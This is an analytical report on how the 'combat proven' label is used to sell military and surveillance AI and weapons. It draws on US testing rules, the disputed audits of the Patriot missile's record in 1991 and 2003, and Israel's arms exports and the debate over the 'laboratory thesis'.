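# "Combat Proven" as a Sales Claim for Military and Surveillance AI, and Its Effect on Safety

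## What "combat proven" means and how weapons and AI systems are normally tested

"Combat proven" is a sales claim that a weapon, sensor or piece of software has been used in war. Arms makers and the governments that help them export use the phrase, and "battle-tested" means the same thing. Sellers of spyware and facial recognition make a similar claim when they cite their products' use on real targets or in wartime searches. None of these phrases has an agreed standard of evidence, so a seller can apply them after one use or ten thousand, whether or not the system performed well.

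The Israel Ministry of Defense's *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026) is a typical example. The announcement, dated 2 June, attributes strong foreign demand partly to "the combat-proven performance of Israeli systems across all theaters of operation". It breaks down the year's sales by region, contract size and a dozen types of product. For the performance, it names the wars but doesn't give software versions, the number of uses, weather or jamming conditions, failures or civilian harm. A press release is not a test report, and buyers may see classified data in private, but outsiders have only the phrase "combat-proven" to go on.

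Companies that do publish numbers choose their own units. Elsight, which makes communication links for drones, describes its Halo product as "battle-tested with over 500,000 operational hours" in a pitch that Soldier Systems (2026) carried. Hours measure how long the product has been used, but a buyer would also want to know how often the link dropped and under what jamming. Shield AI, the American maker of the V-BAT reconnaissance drone, counts flights and targets instead. In April 2025 the company passed 130 sorties (single flights) in Ukraine, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Surpasses 130 V-BAT Sorties in Ukraine*. In December, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had counted more than 35 missions and more than 200 Russian targets identified that year. The two sets of figures can't be combined because sorties and missions are different units and the periods differ.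 Neither set gives a success rate, which would also require the number of flights that failed and the number of targets the drone missed or misidentified.

Still, there is a real argument behind the phrase. Shield AI's managing director for Ukraine, James Lythgoe, told Inside Unmanned Systems that legitimacy "is no longer earned in labs, test ranges, or exercises". Some conditions of war are hard to imitate on a test range, above all an enemy who adapts. Many American drones could not perform in Ukraine, as Fortune noted, and Shield AI spent eight months of 2024 reworking the V-BAT before it passed Ukrainian jamming tests. Battlefield testing, which means trying out or improving a system during real military operations, can therefore teach a developer a great deal. But the phrase "combat proven" leaves out most of that information. The V-BAT's record after the rework applies to the reworked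 drone, and a buyer who hears only "combat proven" cannot tell which version is meant.

### The usual route, and who scores each stage

Testing of a new weapon normally starts in a laboratory, where the developer's engineers check that the parts work, separately and then together. For an AI component, this mostly means running a trained model on stored data. The weapon then goes through trials on a test range, which the US calls developmental testing. These trials mainly check whether the system meets its design specifications. Government test teams plan and run some of them, but the contractor usually stays involved because part of the aim is to find and fix faults.

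The last stage is operational test and evaluation. Ordinary users, not the developer's specialists, operate the system in realistic conditions, and people independent of the developer score the results. In the United States, a civilian Director appointed by the President with Senate approval oversees this stage. PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, a summary of the relevant statute, describes the work as field testing under realistic combat conditions.

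Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code sets stricter rules for operational testing than a sales claim has to meet. The Director must approve the test plan for a major programme in writing before operational testing starts, then report to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the items tested are "effective and suitable for combat". The Pentagon may not go beyond low-rate initial production until that report has arrived. The contractor may not help set the criteria for judging the test, and its employees may not help conduct it, except in roles the Pentagon plans to give them when the system is used in combat. A study based only on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count as operational testing.

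These production rules have two limits that matter for drones and software. They cover major programmes, so a smaller purchase can reach troops without the Director's assessment. Congress also allowed for the Pentagon putting even a major system into use early, in which case the Director reports "as soon as practicable" after that decision. A system can therefore acquire a combat record before independent testers have finished assessing it.

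A good score does not settle whether to buy a system, either. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates three jobs that sales language tends to merge: testing produces data, evaluation judges the data against stated criteria, and a decision-maker, usually outside the test organisation, weighs that judgment against military need, cost and schedule. The paper also describes justified confidence as consisting of a claim, some evidence, and an argument for why evidence gathered under particular conditions supports the claim about the system in service. By that standard, "combat proven" offers a claim and a hint of evidence, but no argument connecting them.

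### How level 9 turns use into a mark of maturity

Buyers also commonly describe how finished a technology is by its technology readiness level (TRL), on a scale from 1 to 9. NASA created the scale in the 1970s and formalised it in 1989, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). The Pentagon endorsed it in 2001.

The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) defines nine levels of technology readiness. At level 1, researchers have observed basic principles. By level 4, components work together in a laboratory, and by level 6, a prototype has worked in a setting that simulates the important stresses of real use. At level 7, the prototype moves into an operational environment such as an aircraft or a vehicle. At level 8, the finished system has passed its tests. Level 9, the highest, is "actual system proven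 through successful mission operations".

The guidebook has separate tables for hardware and software, and they call for different evidence at level 9. For hardware, assessors should look for reports from operational test and evaluation. For software, the description includes "successful operational experience", and the supporting documents are configuration records and a working process for fixing defects found in service. A software rating can therefore rest on the system having been used, without the independent test expected for hardware. Shorter versions of the scale omit this distinction. GAO's *Technology Readiness Levels*, from the US government's audit office, describes a level 9 technology as one that has "successfully operated in its intended environment". MITRE's *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026), from a non-profit that does research for the US government, reduces the scale to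 a question, "Proven under mission conditions?", and lists a separate software readiness level as coming soon. A salesman whose system is in use at the front can answer yes without having seen a test report.

Assessors rate a single critical technology, not a whole product, and the Department of Defense cautions that the levels "are not a measure of design validity". Its guidebook is advisory, not binding, and notes that commercial firms also conduct their own readiness assessments, sometimes with the research team as assessor. Level 9 was meant to help a programme manager decide whether a technology is mature enough to build into a larger system. The rating does not include a failure rate or a count of people harmed.

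*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025), written by one author from the US Air Force and one from the National Intelligence University, argues that the technology readiness scale suits AI poorly because it was designed with hardware in mind and rewards milestones of technical integration. Mechanical systems tend to fail in predictable, repeatable ways, so a successful demonstration is decent evidence about the next use. A learned model can do extremely well on data that resembles its training set and then fail on an unfamiliar scene. It could reach level 7, a working prototype in an operational environment, and still have that weakness, because the scale doesn't require anyone to ask what data the model learned from.

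They propose five additional gates for an AI system:

- alignment, meaning that its behaviour stays within commanders' intent and the rules of engagement
- justified confidence, from tests across many conditions
- governance, including control over versions and monitoring after fielding
- data readiness, or whether the training and test data suit the mission
- human readiness, or whether users understand the system's limits

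Browne and Bailey's diagnosis is stronger than their remedy, though it needs one qualification. The Pentagon does have a software table, which mentions representative data at levels 3 and 4. But that requirement applies at the prototype stage and is absent by level 9, which rather supports their complaint. Their five proposed gates have no numerical thresholds, and Browne and Bailey do not report a trial of the gates on a fielded weapon. They concede that complete assurance of alignment is arguably impossible and that governance can turn into box-checking.

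### Why an old combat record is a weaker guide for AI

Unlike a rifle, software may change from one year to the next. Developers retrain models, change thresholds and add sensors, and each change makes the combat record weaker evidence about the product on sale. Smart Shooter, an Israeli company, makes a rifle sight that uses computer vision to track targets. A May 2026 announcement in EDR Magazine describes the model that the US Army bought as both "combat-proven" and "an enhanced configuration" with new connections to outside sensors. The older configuration's record may well apply to the new one, but somebody has to show that it does, and the answer could differ for the aiming software and the new data links.

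The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats this as a general problem. It lists rapid configuration changes and models' sensitivity to small changes in input among the factors that make it harder to generalise from particular tests. Richard and colleagues use the term "evidence currency" for the assumption that a past test result still holds. They find this assumption fragile for ordinary machine learning, because the operating environment changes after release. The assumption is weaker still for AI agents that keep a memory, because their behaviour can change while the version number stays the same.

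The other source of decay is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions an AI system was trained or tested in and those it meets in use. Suppose a company trains a vehicle detector on drone footage of open fields in winter, where dark trucks stand out against snow and warm engines against cold ground. It performs well for an army in those conditions, finding 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flagging one civilian vehicle in a thousand. A second army then buys the "combat-proven" detector for use in a tropical city. There, trees and awnings hide half of each vehicle, the asphalt is as warm as the engines, and delivery vans far outnumber army trucks.

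| Invented setting | Military vehicles present | Civilian vehicles present | Military vehicles found | Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter fields | 100 | 200 | 95 | 0.2 | 99.8% |
| City, same error rates | 10 | 50,000 | 9.5 | 50 | 16% |
| City, worse error rates (finds 70%, wrongly flags 1%) | 10 | 50,000 | 7 | 500 | 1.4% |

In the middle row, the detector works exactly as well in the city as in the fields, but five alarms in six would still be false because there are so many more civilian vehicles to misidentify. The last row adds a modest loss of accuracy, which makes almost every alarm false. The winter record was accurate, but the detector faced a different problem then.

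Independent testers can look for this before a purchase. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires a set of test data that the developer never sees, including examples unlike the training data. Testers must also support a new evaluation when an update or gradual drift changes a fielded system's performance. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature, so it does not cover some of the systems that armed forces now most want to buy.

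### Reliable, safe and fast are different things

Reliability is how often a system does what it is meant to do under stated conditions. Safety is a low rate of failures that harm operators, bystanders or people wrongly targeted or watched. A system can have one without the other. In the table's middle row, the detector finds military vehicles as reliably as before, but the number of civilian vehicles it puts in danger has risen from almost none to 50. A loitering munition (a drone that flies over an area and then destroys itself by striking a target) might fail to launch one time in three without hurting anyone. Its users would rightly call it unreliable, but it would be safer than one that always launches and sometimes hits the wrong truck.

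The Department of Defense's AI testing manual describes system safety in terms of unnecessary harm to "users, equipment, or other systems". The phrase omits bystanders, although the manual separately tells testers to evaluate the consequences of system errors and to apply the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Laboratory scores do not fill this gap. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of a model may not correlate directly with operational performance. Whether a false alarm leads to a death also depends on how people respond to it. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, warn that operators who are supposed to verify a machine's targets may become too willing to accept them.

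Speed can also mean two different things. The first is how soon a product, and then its next version, reaches troops. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was referring to this when he called the purchase of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow". The second is how quickly targets are produced. Military leaders credit Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to search drone and satellite footage, with greatly cutting the time it takes to find and strike targets. Toh and Ayoub report pressure for both kinds of speed, along with cuts to the Pentagon's independent testing, and find that many claims about the technology's effectiveness remain untested.

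Careful testing delays fielding. Browne and Bailey expect that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases before anyone can have statistical confidence in it. A system fielded early gets a combat record by being used. If buyers accept that record in place of test results, a seller benefits from getting its system into a war first and has little reason to wait for testing. But early fielding may also make systems more reliable, since developers learn at the front what to repair, and buyers may know this and check the results. So it is unclear whether buyers reward speed over reliability. If they do, the question is then which rules on testing, purchasing, exports or human rights could correct this.

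## The Patriot missile: how a claimed combat success rate fell under audit

The Patriot is an American air defence system made by Raytheon. It began as a weapon against aircraft, and in the 1980s the US Army adapted it to stop short-range ballistic missiles. It has no learned model and so isn't AI in today's sense, but it is highly automated. A computer tracks targets, classifies them and guides the interceptor missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War it became the first missile defence system used in a war, and television viewers around the world saw its apparent hits.

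Officials supported viewers' impression that the Patriot was working. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the US forces, once put its record at 33 successes out of 33, and President George Bush put it at 41 out of 42, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reports that the official success rate fell after the war, from 96% in March 1991 to 69% in May 1991 and 59% in April 1992, where it stayed. All the missiles had been fired by February 1991, so these declines came from rescoring the same engagements.

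The success rates are per engagement, which means one incoming Scud missile and all the Patriots launched at it. There were about 44 engagements, roughly 16 over Israel and 28 over Saudi Arabia (the exact numbers are classified). In April 1992 the Army claimed success in 40% of the Israeli engagements and 70% of the Saudi ones, or about 26 of 44 (59%). The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* (1992) gives the Army's last figure as 52%. The committee counted destroyed Scuds, so it may have left out those that a Patriot only diverted or weakened.

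### What the auditors could confirm

GAO, then the General Accounting Office, examined the claims twice in 1992. In April, Davis (1992) testified for GAO to a House subcommittee, in *Operation Desert Storm*, that the documents behind the 70% claim did not support it. By then the Army was already rescoring the engagements. In September, GAO checked the new scores in a separate report, *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), concentrating on the roughly 11 engagements in which the Army had high confidence that a Patriot had destroyed or disabled the warhead.

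| Out of about 44 Scuds engaged | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Army claimed a success | 26 | 59% |
| Army had high confidence in a warhead kill | 11 | 25% |
| GAO found strong evidence of a warhead kill | 4 | 9% |

Strong evidence included a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, or radar data showing that the Scud had slowed sharply amid debris. For the other seven high-confidence cases (16% of the total), GAO found only weaker support, such as computer data showing an interception or a report of no damage on the ground.

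The 9% is the share of engagements for which good evidence of a kill happened to survive, not Patriot's true success rate. A Patriot might have destroyed a warhead over open desert where nobody collected the pieces, and that kill would not be among the four counted. GAO concluded that the data needed to determine the true rate did not exist. In *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, a Congressional Research Service report, Hildreth (1992) also found too little data for high confidence in the Army's claims, but allowed that later evidence might prove them right.

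### How misses could count as hits

Most of the evidence was lost at the time. The Army did not routinely run data recorders on its Patriot control units, apparently because it feared the recorders would cause malfunctions. Crews could print some tracking data by pressing a button, but they seldom did so in combat.

An explosion did not show that a Patriot had destroyed its target. Patriots of that period detonated close to the target and sprayed it with metal pellets. An interceptor that missed blew itself up after a set delay, so people on the ground saw a flash either way. The crew's screen could also mislead them. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the computer registered a "probable kill" when the interceptor detonated near the point where the target should have been. The fuse could go off at up to six times the distance needed for a likely kill, and the computer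 would still record one. Iraq's modified Scuds also tended to break up on the way down, and at least 45% of the 158 Patriots launched were fired at debris or false targets.

A thorough ground search could have corrected the count, but only one engineer searched in Saudi Arabia, for 5 days in February 1991 and 19 days in March. He covered about a third of the engagements there and reached each site days or weeks late, often after people had filled the crater and removed the debris. In his draft report, he assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless he found damage the warhead had caused, although some units had never looked for such damage. Davis also describes a photograph that supposedly showed a disabled warhead but actually showed a fuel tank.

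The Army's other main source was a spreadsheet compiled from telephone calls. In several entries, operators reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The officer responsible for the spreadsheet told GAO that he kept it to follow events and never meant it as an analysis of performance.

Hildreth found that, so far as the Army had a system for resolving gaps and contradictions, it favoured sources that pointed to a kill. Random errors would have produced some missed kills as well as false ones. The scorers also had a stake in the result. They came from the Patriot programme office and related Army offices, and had support from Raytheon. The Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for analysis by April 1992. In The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, a Raytheon spokesman called the weapon "very, very important"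 to the company's finances.

The false claims could have arisen without anyone lying. The House committee thought Bush and Schwarzkopf probably did not know their claims were false, and the Army argued that it had been fighting a war, not running a test range. Sullivan and colleagues concluded that a weapon's maker and programme office should never be the only ones to judge its combat record. They wanted technical staff to accompany new weapons into the field and preserve the data, treating combat as a continuation of testing.

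The claimed success rate also looked better because it left out how many missiles the Army fired. Even if all 26 claimed successes were real, the Army fired about six Patriots for each one. The deputy project manager told GAO that the number of missiles launched had no bearing on effectiveness, but GAO disagreed. That number would presumably matter to a buyer with a limited stock of interceptors.

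Range tests had not predicted the trouble, either. By the Army's account, the interceptor had passed all its engineering tests against missile targets. But the Army had designed it for Soviet missiles that flew at 5,200 to 5,900 feet per second, and the Iraqi version reached 6,500 to 7,200. Engineers changed the software within a week of the invasion of Kuwait and kept changing it during the war. Such fixes are the most useful result of battlefield testing, but they can come too late. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes a software timing fault that made tracking less accurate the longer a battery ran. Israeli data had pointed to the problem after eight hours of continuous running. Two weeks later, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours when it searched the wrong part of the sky and a Scud destroyed a barracks, one day before the corrected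 software arrived.

### Postol's videotapes

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleague George Lewis tried to reconstruct the missing record from television footage. An ordinary video camera takes 30 frames a second. At the altitude of a typical first interception, a Scud moved about 70 metres between frames, while a Patriot had to detonate within 5 to 10 metres of the warhead to destroy it. Video can therefore prove a wide miss but not a hit.

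Suppose the Scud travels a distance *j* between two frames, and in the first frame that shows the explosion, the Scud is *N* × *j* away from it. The Patriot exploded after the previous frame, so the Scud has moved at most *j* since the explosion. The Patriot therefore missed by at least (*N* − 1) × *j*. Postol and Lewis called an attempt a clear miss only if *N* was 3 or more, which at that height means at least 140 metres. A slanted camera angle doesn't change *N*, because it shortens both distances on the screen in the same proportion.

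They scored 24 of 32 interception attempts as clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball overlapped the Scud, so they looked for further signs, such as an object falling out of the fireball and causing a flash on the ground. Adding Scuds with less complete footage brought the total to 29 engagements. They scored 28 as failures, and in the other the Scud may have fallen outside the defended area. They found no confirmed warhead kill.

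Critics disputed nearly every step of the video analysis. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reported that experts from universities, industry and government considered the tapes unreliable because of their poor image quality, slow frame rate and lack of depth. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist then at a Washington think tank, argued that after a perfect interception the next frame would show the explosion behind the Scud, so an analyst would mistake a hit for a miss. He also suggested that the flashes on the ground might come from burning fuel or a dud's impact, and later that the leading object on the tapes might be a piece of the missile's body.

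Sullivan and colleagues, a panel appointed by the American Physical Society, reviewed the objections. The frame-rate problem is real, but the one-frame allowance in the formula already covers it. The leading objects reached the ground in about 10 seconds, as a warhead would, while an empty fuel tank would have taken 25 to 50 seconds. The Army had reported only three duds among the Scuds that Patriots engaged, far too few to explain 18 ground flashes. But the panel rejected Postol and Lewis's view that air friction alone made the Scuds glow. One of its six members also had doubts about which object was the warhead, though he supported the overall conclusions.

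The panel also compared the two sides' totals, which are harder to dispute than any single frame. The Army counted 18 failures in the whole war, while Postol and Lewis counted 26 in the filmed engagements alone, after dropping doubtful and possibly duplicate cases. The two counts can't both be right even if every unfilmed engagement was a success, so the conflict doesn't depend on whether the filmed engagements were typical.

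But the panel had not measured the tapes itself, and the Army's score for each Scud remained classified. In 1994 the American Physical Society offered to study the tapes and the Army's data together. The Pentagon declined, saying another review would add little. Patriot's true success rate in 1991 therefore remains unknown, though 59% is very hard to reconcile with the footage.

### What buyers did next

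The best-documented response to Patriot's perceived success came from Washington. Hildreth writes that this perception helped to justify budget requests for improving the system and for wider missile defence programmes. The audits did not end support for this work. The Army upgraded the existing missile and later fielded a new interceptor, the PAC-3, which destroys its target by hitting it.

There is much less evidence about exports. Four coalition partners deployed 22 Patriot fire units in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, alongside up to 40 American ones, but that count does not show when each country bought its Patriots or whether the claims of 1991 influenced the decision. A government within range of ballistic missiles might have wanted even a mediocre defence.

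### The shootdowns of 2003

Patriot did better against missiles in its second war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Other sensors confirmed eight successes, and the board judged the ninth probable. Nine is a small sample, and these missiles were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and, unlike them, did not break up. Boese noted in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that the older PAC-2 made most of the interceptions, although early reports had credited the more celebrated PAC-3.

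In the same weeks, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. These shootdowns were 2 of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%, but about one per 20,000 coalition sorties, of which there were some 41,000. Both rates can be true because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered real targets, as with the vehicle detector in the invented city.

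Britain's inquiry found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types found worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably lost power without any warning to the crew, and the battery lacked both the codes for a second identification mode and a direct link to its headquarters. The Army had trained the operators to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not trained them to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

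The American investigation gave more weight to the transponder. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Eleven days after the Tornado was shot down, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) explains that each report increased confidence in the others, although all repeated the same error. The Defense Science Board criticised the batteries' largely automatic operation and recommended giving operators more control. It also blamed the identification system, which was already known from exercises to perform poorly, and weak communication between air defence units.

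*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory study, connects these deaths to the earlier war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully fix the fault and the Army did not cover it in training. Hawley argues that Patriot's "seeming success" against the Scuds had encouraged its users to trust the system without question. He made this judgment in retrospect from documents and interviews, and it can't separate the influence of 1991 from that of the faulty transponder or the poor communications. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports a further explanation from an Army briefing, that operators had lost some of their skill at following aircraft after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles.

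The Army later ran an operational test of software meant to correct the problems of 2003. Hawley reports that friendly-fire errors, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software to units mostly did not address the human performance and training problems that the test exposed.

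## Israel: the combat record as an export policy

The Israel Ministry of Defense presents a whole national industry as combat proven, whereas the disputed Patriot claims concerned one weapon. The ministry has several stakes in this claim because its army uses the weapons, one of its agencies licenses their export, and its SIBAT directorate promotes them to foreign governments. Exports also help pay for the army, and the ministry's director general, Amir Baram, says the budget for building up its forces "relies heavily" on export partnerships.

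None of these offices is an independent tester. In about 2015, SIBAT published a directory of Israeli suppliers that advertises "operationally-proven" systems, but a disclaimer leaves the companies responsible for the accuracy of what they submit.

### What the record total contains

In the 2026 announcement that praised its systems' combat-proven performance, Israel's Ministry of Defense reported $19.2 billion in export contracts for 2025, nearly 30% more than in 2024. The total covers contracts signed that year, not weapons delivered, and relies on amounts reported by the companies. The ministry also says that exports have quadrupled in a decade, but the yearly totals in its *Israel Defense Exports Update* (2026) show a smaller rise, to 3.3 times the 2015 total of $5.8 billion.

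The table compares the 2025 breakdown with the one in the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* (2025). The dollar values are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Selected categories | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 | Value in 2024 | Value in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles, rockets and air defence | 48% | 29% | $7.1bn | $5.6bn |
| Observation and optronics | 6% | 22% | $0.9bn | $4.2bn |
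| Radar and electronic warfare | 8% | 11% | $1.2bn | $2.1bn |
| Command, control and communications | 2% | 7% | $0.3bn | $1.3bn |
| Drones | 1% | 4% | $0.1bn | $0.8bn |
| Intelligence, information and cyber | 4% | 2% | $0.6bn | $0.4bn |

Sales of observation equipment and optronics (cameras, thermal imagers, sights and similar devices) grew by about $3.3 billion, three quarters of the year's total increase.

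The ministry has no category for AI, so AI's share of the total is unknown. Surveillance made up somewhere from 2% of the total, if only intelligence and cyber systems count, to perhaps 24%, if observation and optronics are added. The higher figure includes ordinary rifle sights and leaves out any AI inside drones or interceptors.

The most publicly debated products may bring in little of the defence export revenue. Spyware such as NSO Group's presumably falls under the "intelligence and cyber" category. Facial recognition such as Corsight's may also fall there, or outside defence exports. The army developed Lavender and the Gospel, its software for choosing targets in Gaza, for its own use. But revenue is a poor guide to harm, because a spyware licence costs far less than a missile battery and a government can use it against many people.

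### Whether the combat record caused the rise

Defence Minister Israel Katz sees a "clear and unmistakable thread" between battlefield achievements and exports. His officials gave other reasons in the same announcement. Yair Kulas, who heads SIBAT, first noted that many countries had raised their defence budgets. Baram mentioned the army's successes but also a reform that reduced regulation and opened new markets.

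Exports were already growing quickly before the war that began in October 2023, so that war can't explain all of the growth. They rose by 34% in 2021, a faster rate than in 2025, and by only 4% in 2023. Ynetnews' *Elbit Systems signs record $2.3 billion weapons deal with undisclosed international buyer* dates the surge in demand to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which fits the later growth but not the jump in 2021. Israeli weapons already had combat records from earlier wars, so the "combat proven" label may have helped sales throughout this period.

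Rising budgets are not a full explanation either, because they help every exporter. The Associated Press' *Israel's weapons exports reach highest record* (2026) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute ranking in which Israel overtook the United Kingdom to become the seventh-largest arms supplier, so something specific to Israel or Britain must also have contributed. Experts told the news agency that governments choose Israeli weapons because they can watch them work in real time.

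That explanation fits the largest single sale poorly. Germany bought Arrow 3, which intercepts long-range missiles, in 2023, according to Ynetnews. Breaking Defense's *Israel’s defense exports reach record $19 billion in 2025* (2026) lists Arrow 3 among the systems that Israel first used in the wars since October 2023, so Germany had little or no combat record to go on. Press accounts attribute the 2024 surge in European sales to this deal. Globes' *Israel’s defense exports hit new record* (2026) values it at $3.5 billion, while Fabian (2026), in *Israeli arms sales break record for 5th year in row*, gives $4.6 billion. Even at the lower price, exports in 2024 would have fallen without the deal, although Katz had called that year's record "a direct result" of military successes.

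The German Arrow 3 deal also distorts the comparison with 2025. Air defence sales fell by about $1.5 billion that year, despite Israel's June war with Iran, which seems to count against the combat explanation. Excluding the German deal from the 2024 total, sales rose from at most $3.6 billion to $5.6 billion, which seems to support it. However, Rafael, a state-owned arms company, recently sold Romania $2.2 billion worth of air defence systems, and that contract alone could account for most of the rise.

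Drone sales are more awkward for the ministry, because they fell even after two years in which Israel had used drones heavily. Lappin and Binnie's *Israel announces surge in defence exports to Arab countries* puts them at $3.1 billion in 2022, a quarter of all defence exports that year. By 2025 they had dropped to about $0.8 billion.

About $10 billion of the 2025 total came from government-to-government deals, in which defence ministries sign on behalf of the companies. Globes attributes this trend to buyers who want production lines and technical knowledge transferred, in some cases worth about 30% of the deal. A buyer could insist on these terms and still have chosen the weapon for its combat record.

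Easier licensing probably explains less of 2025's export contracts than the ministry implies. Baram approved most of a committee's proposals, which included exempting more countries and products from marketing licences, only in November of that year, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Advances Major Reform to Boost Defense Exports* (2025). Katz still had to give final approval and one exemption needed new legislation, so the new rules had at most six weeks to affect the year's contracts. Earlier changes had more time to take effect. The ministry's announcement for 2023, *For the Third Consecutive Year, Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports*, already cited reduced regulation.

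Politics also affects arms sales. Elbit Systems, Israel's largest weapons firm, signed a $2.3 billion contract with an unnamed customer in 2025, worth about half of that year's increase. The New Arab's *UAE revealed as secret buyer* identifies the customer as the United Arab Emirates, which had been waiting for American F-35 fighters, and notes that Israel was far more willing than the US to sell the Emirates military technology. A buyer in that position might accept a weapon with no combat record.

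The combat record probably helped sales, but these figures cannot show by how much. The ministry doesn't name the buyers, so outsiders can't ask them what evidence they saw or whether they ran their own tests.

Kulas does seem to believe the label is valuable. He told Globes that Israel is no longer the only country with it, because Ukraine now makes products, uses them on the battlefield and then markets them. Fabian reports that ministry officials were worried about this competition even as they announced record sales. Patriot's history shows that Israel was never the only country with the label, but officials who deal with customers evidently see it as an advantage they could lose.

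### The laboratory thesis

Some of Israel's harshest critics agree with its defence minister that combat use sells weapons. Jeff Halper, an anthropologist and activist, argued in his book *War Against the People* that occupying Palestinian territory gives Israel, a small country, standing with major powers and a "testing ground" for weapons, security systems and methods of controlling a population. A 2017 Mondoweiss review, also titled *War Against the People*, quotes his conclusion that Israel could not otherwise compete in the world's arms and security markets.

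The journalist Antony Loewenstein developed the argument in *The Palestine Laboratory* (2023). In a passage quoted in Leiden University's *Book Review*, he describes equipment "conveniently tested on occupied Palestinians, then marketed as 'battle-tested'". His examples include drones, facial recognition and biometric databases as well as weapons.

People in the industry have said much the same. Portside's *Gaza “Laboratory” Boosts Profits of Israel’s War Industry*, an article hostile to the trade, collects several examples. Guy Keren, who ran the security technology company iHLS, explained the sector's productivity by saying "we are checking our systems live". The head of Magal, which makes border fences with sensors, reportedly called Gaza a "showroom". An Israeli brigadier general told a border security convention in Texas in 2012 that Gaza was "a great laboratory".

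A company representative told the Danish scholar Leila Stockmarr that the army orders a product, uses it in the field and then demands corrections from the company's engineers. The representative said the company puts this feedback into its next bid. "Thus every time the military uses Israeli HLS [homeland security] technology ..." the representative said.

The ministry told the Associated Press that it uses its equipment to defend the country and denied using battlefields as testing grounds. That may be true of its motive, but the practice the representative described is battlefield testing, whether or not anyone orders an operation for that purpose.

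None of this shows that the products work well. Everyone quoted above had an interest in making Israeli equipment sound proven, and none of them gave a failure rate. On 7 October 2023 Hamas fighters broke through the barriers around Gaza, one of the most heavily monitored places in the world. Loewenstein attributes the disaster to "technical hubris". Export contracts still reached new records in 2024 and 2025, though most of those customers were not buying fences or sensors.

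### Machold's objection and the replies

Rhys Machold, who teaches international relations at the University of Glasgow, named this argument the laboratory thesis and became its main critic on the left. He had done fieldwork in Israel, including interviews with security companies. Machold (2014), in *Mobility and the model*, argued that Israeli firms had to win over foreign audiences rather than simply export an expertise that everyone already recognised. Those audiences' acceptance then made the firms global authorities.

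Machold's article *Reconsidering the laboratory thesis* (2018) turned this into an objection to fellow critics of Israel. He wrote that the thesis has real insights but reinforces "misleading ideological tropes". Shir Hever, in a review of Machold's later work, says more plainly that activists repeat the arms companies' own rhetoric without checking it. Loewenstein has written of an industry "tested and perfected on occupied Palestinians". He means this as an accusation, but a buyer might take it only as confirmation that the product works.

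In *Fabricating Homeland Security*, Machold (2024) describes how Israel's security industry set out to sell advice and equipment to Indian governments after the 2008 terrorist attacks in Mumbai. In *The Myth of Israeli Innovation* (Jewish Currents, 2025), he argues that the story of Israeli ingenuity hides how much Israel depends on Western arms, money and political protection. For example, the Merkava tank has an American engine and transmission, and an intelligence unit known for its AI work relied on Microsoft's cloud to store surveillance data. He also thinks most of the destruction in Gaza required no advanced technology.

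Loewenstein and Machold debated the idea in Jewish Currents' *Debating the "Palestine Laboratory"* (2025). Machold pointed out that Germany and Italy rank just above Israel among arms exporters and Spain just below, and asked, "Where are their laboratories?" He also mentioned the Arava, an Israeli aircraft of the 1970s and 1980s that was too poor for Israel's own forces and ended up in Central America.

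The comparison with Germany, Italy and Spain is a good test of Halper's strong claim, because it clearly shows that countries can become large arms exporters without fighting a major war. It counts less against the weaker claim that a combat record helps, because Israel has far fewer people than the other three, and Machold conceded that its exports per head are the highest among the top ten exporters.

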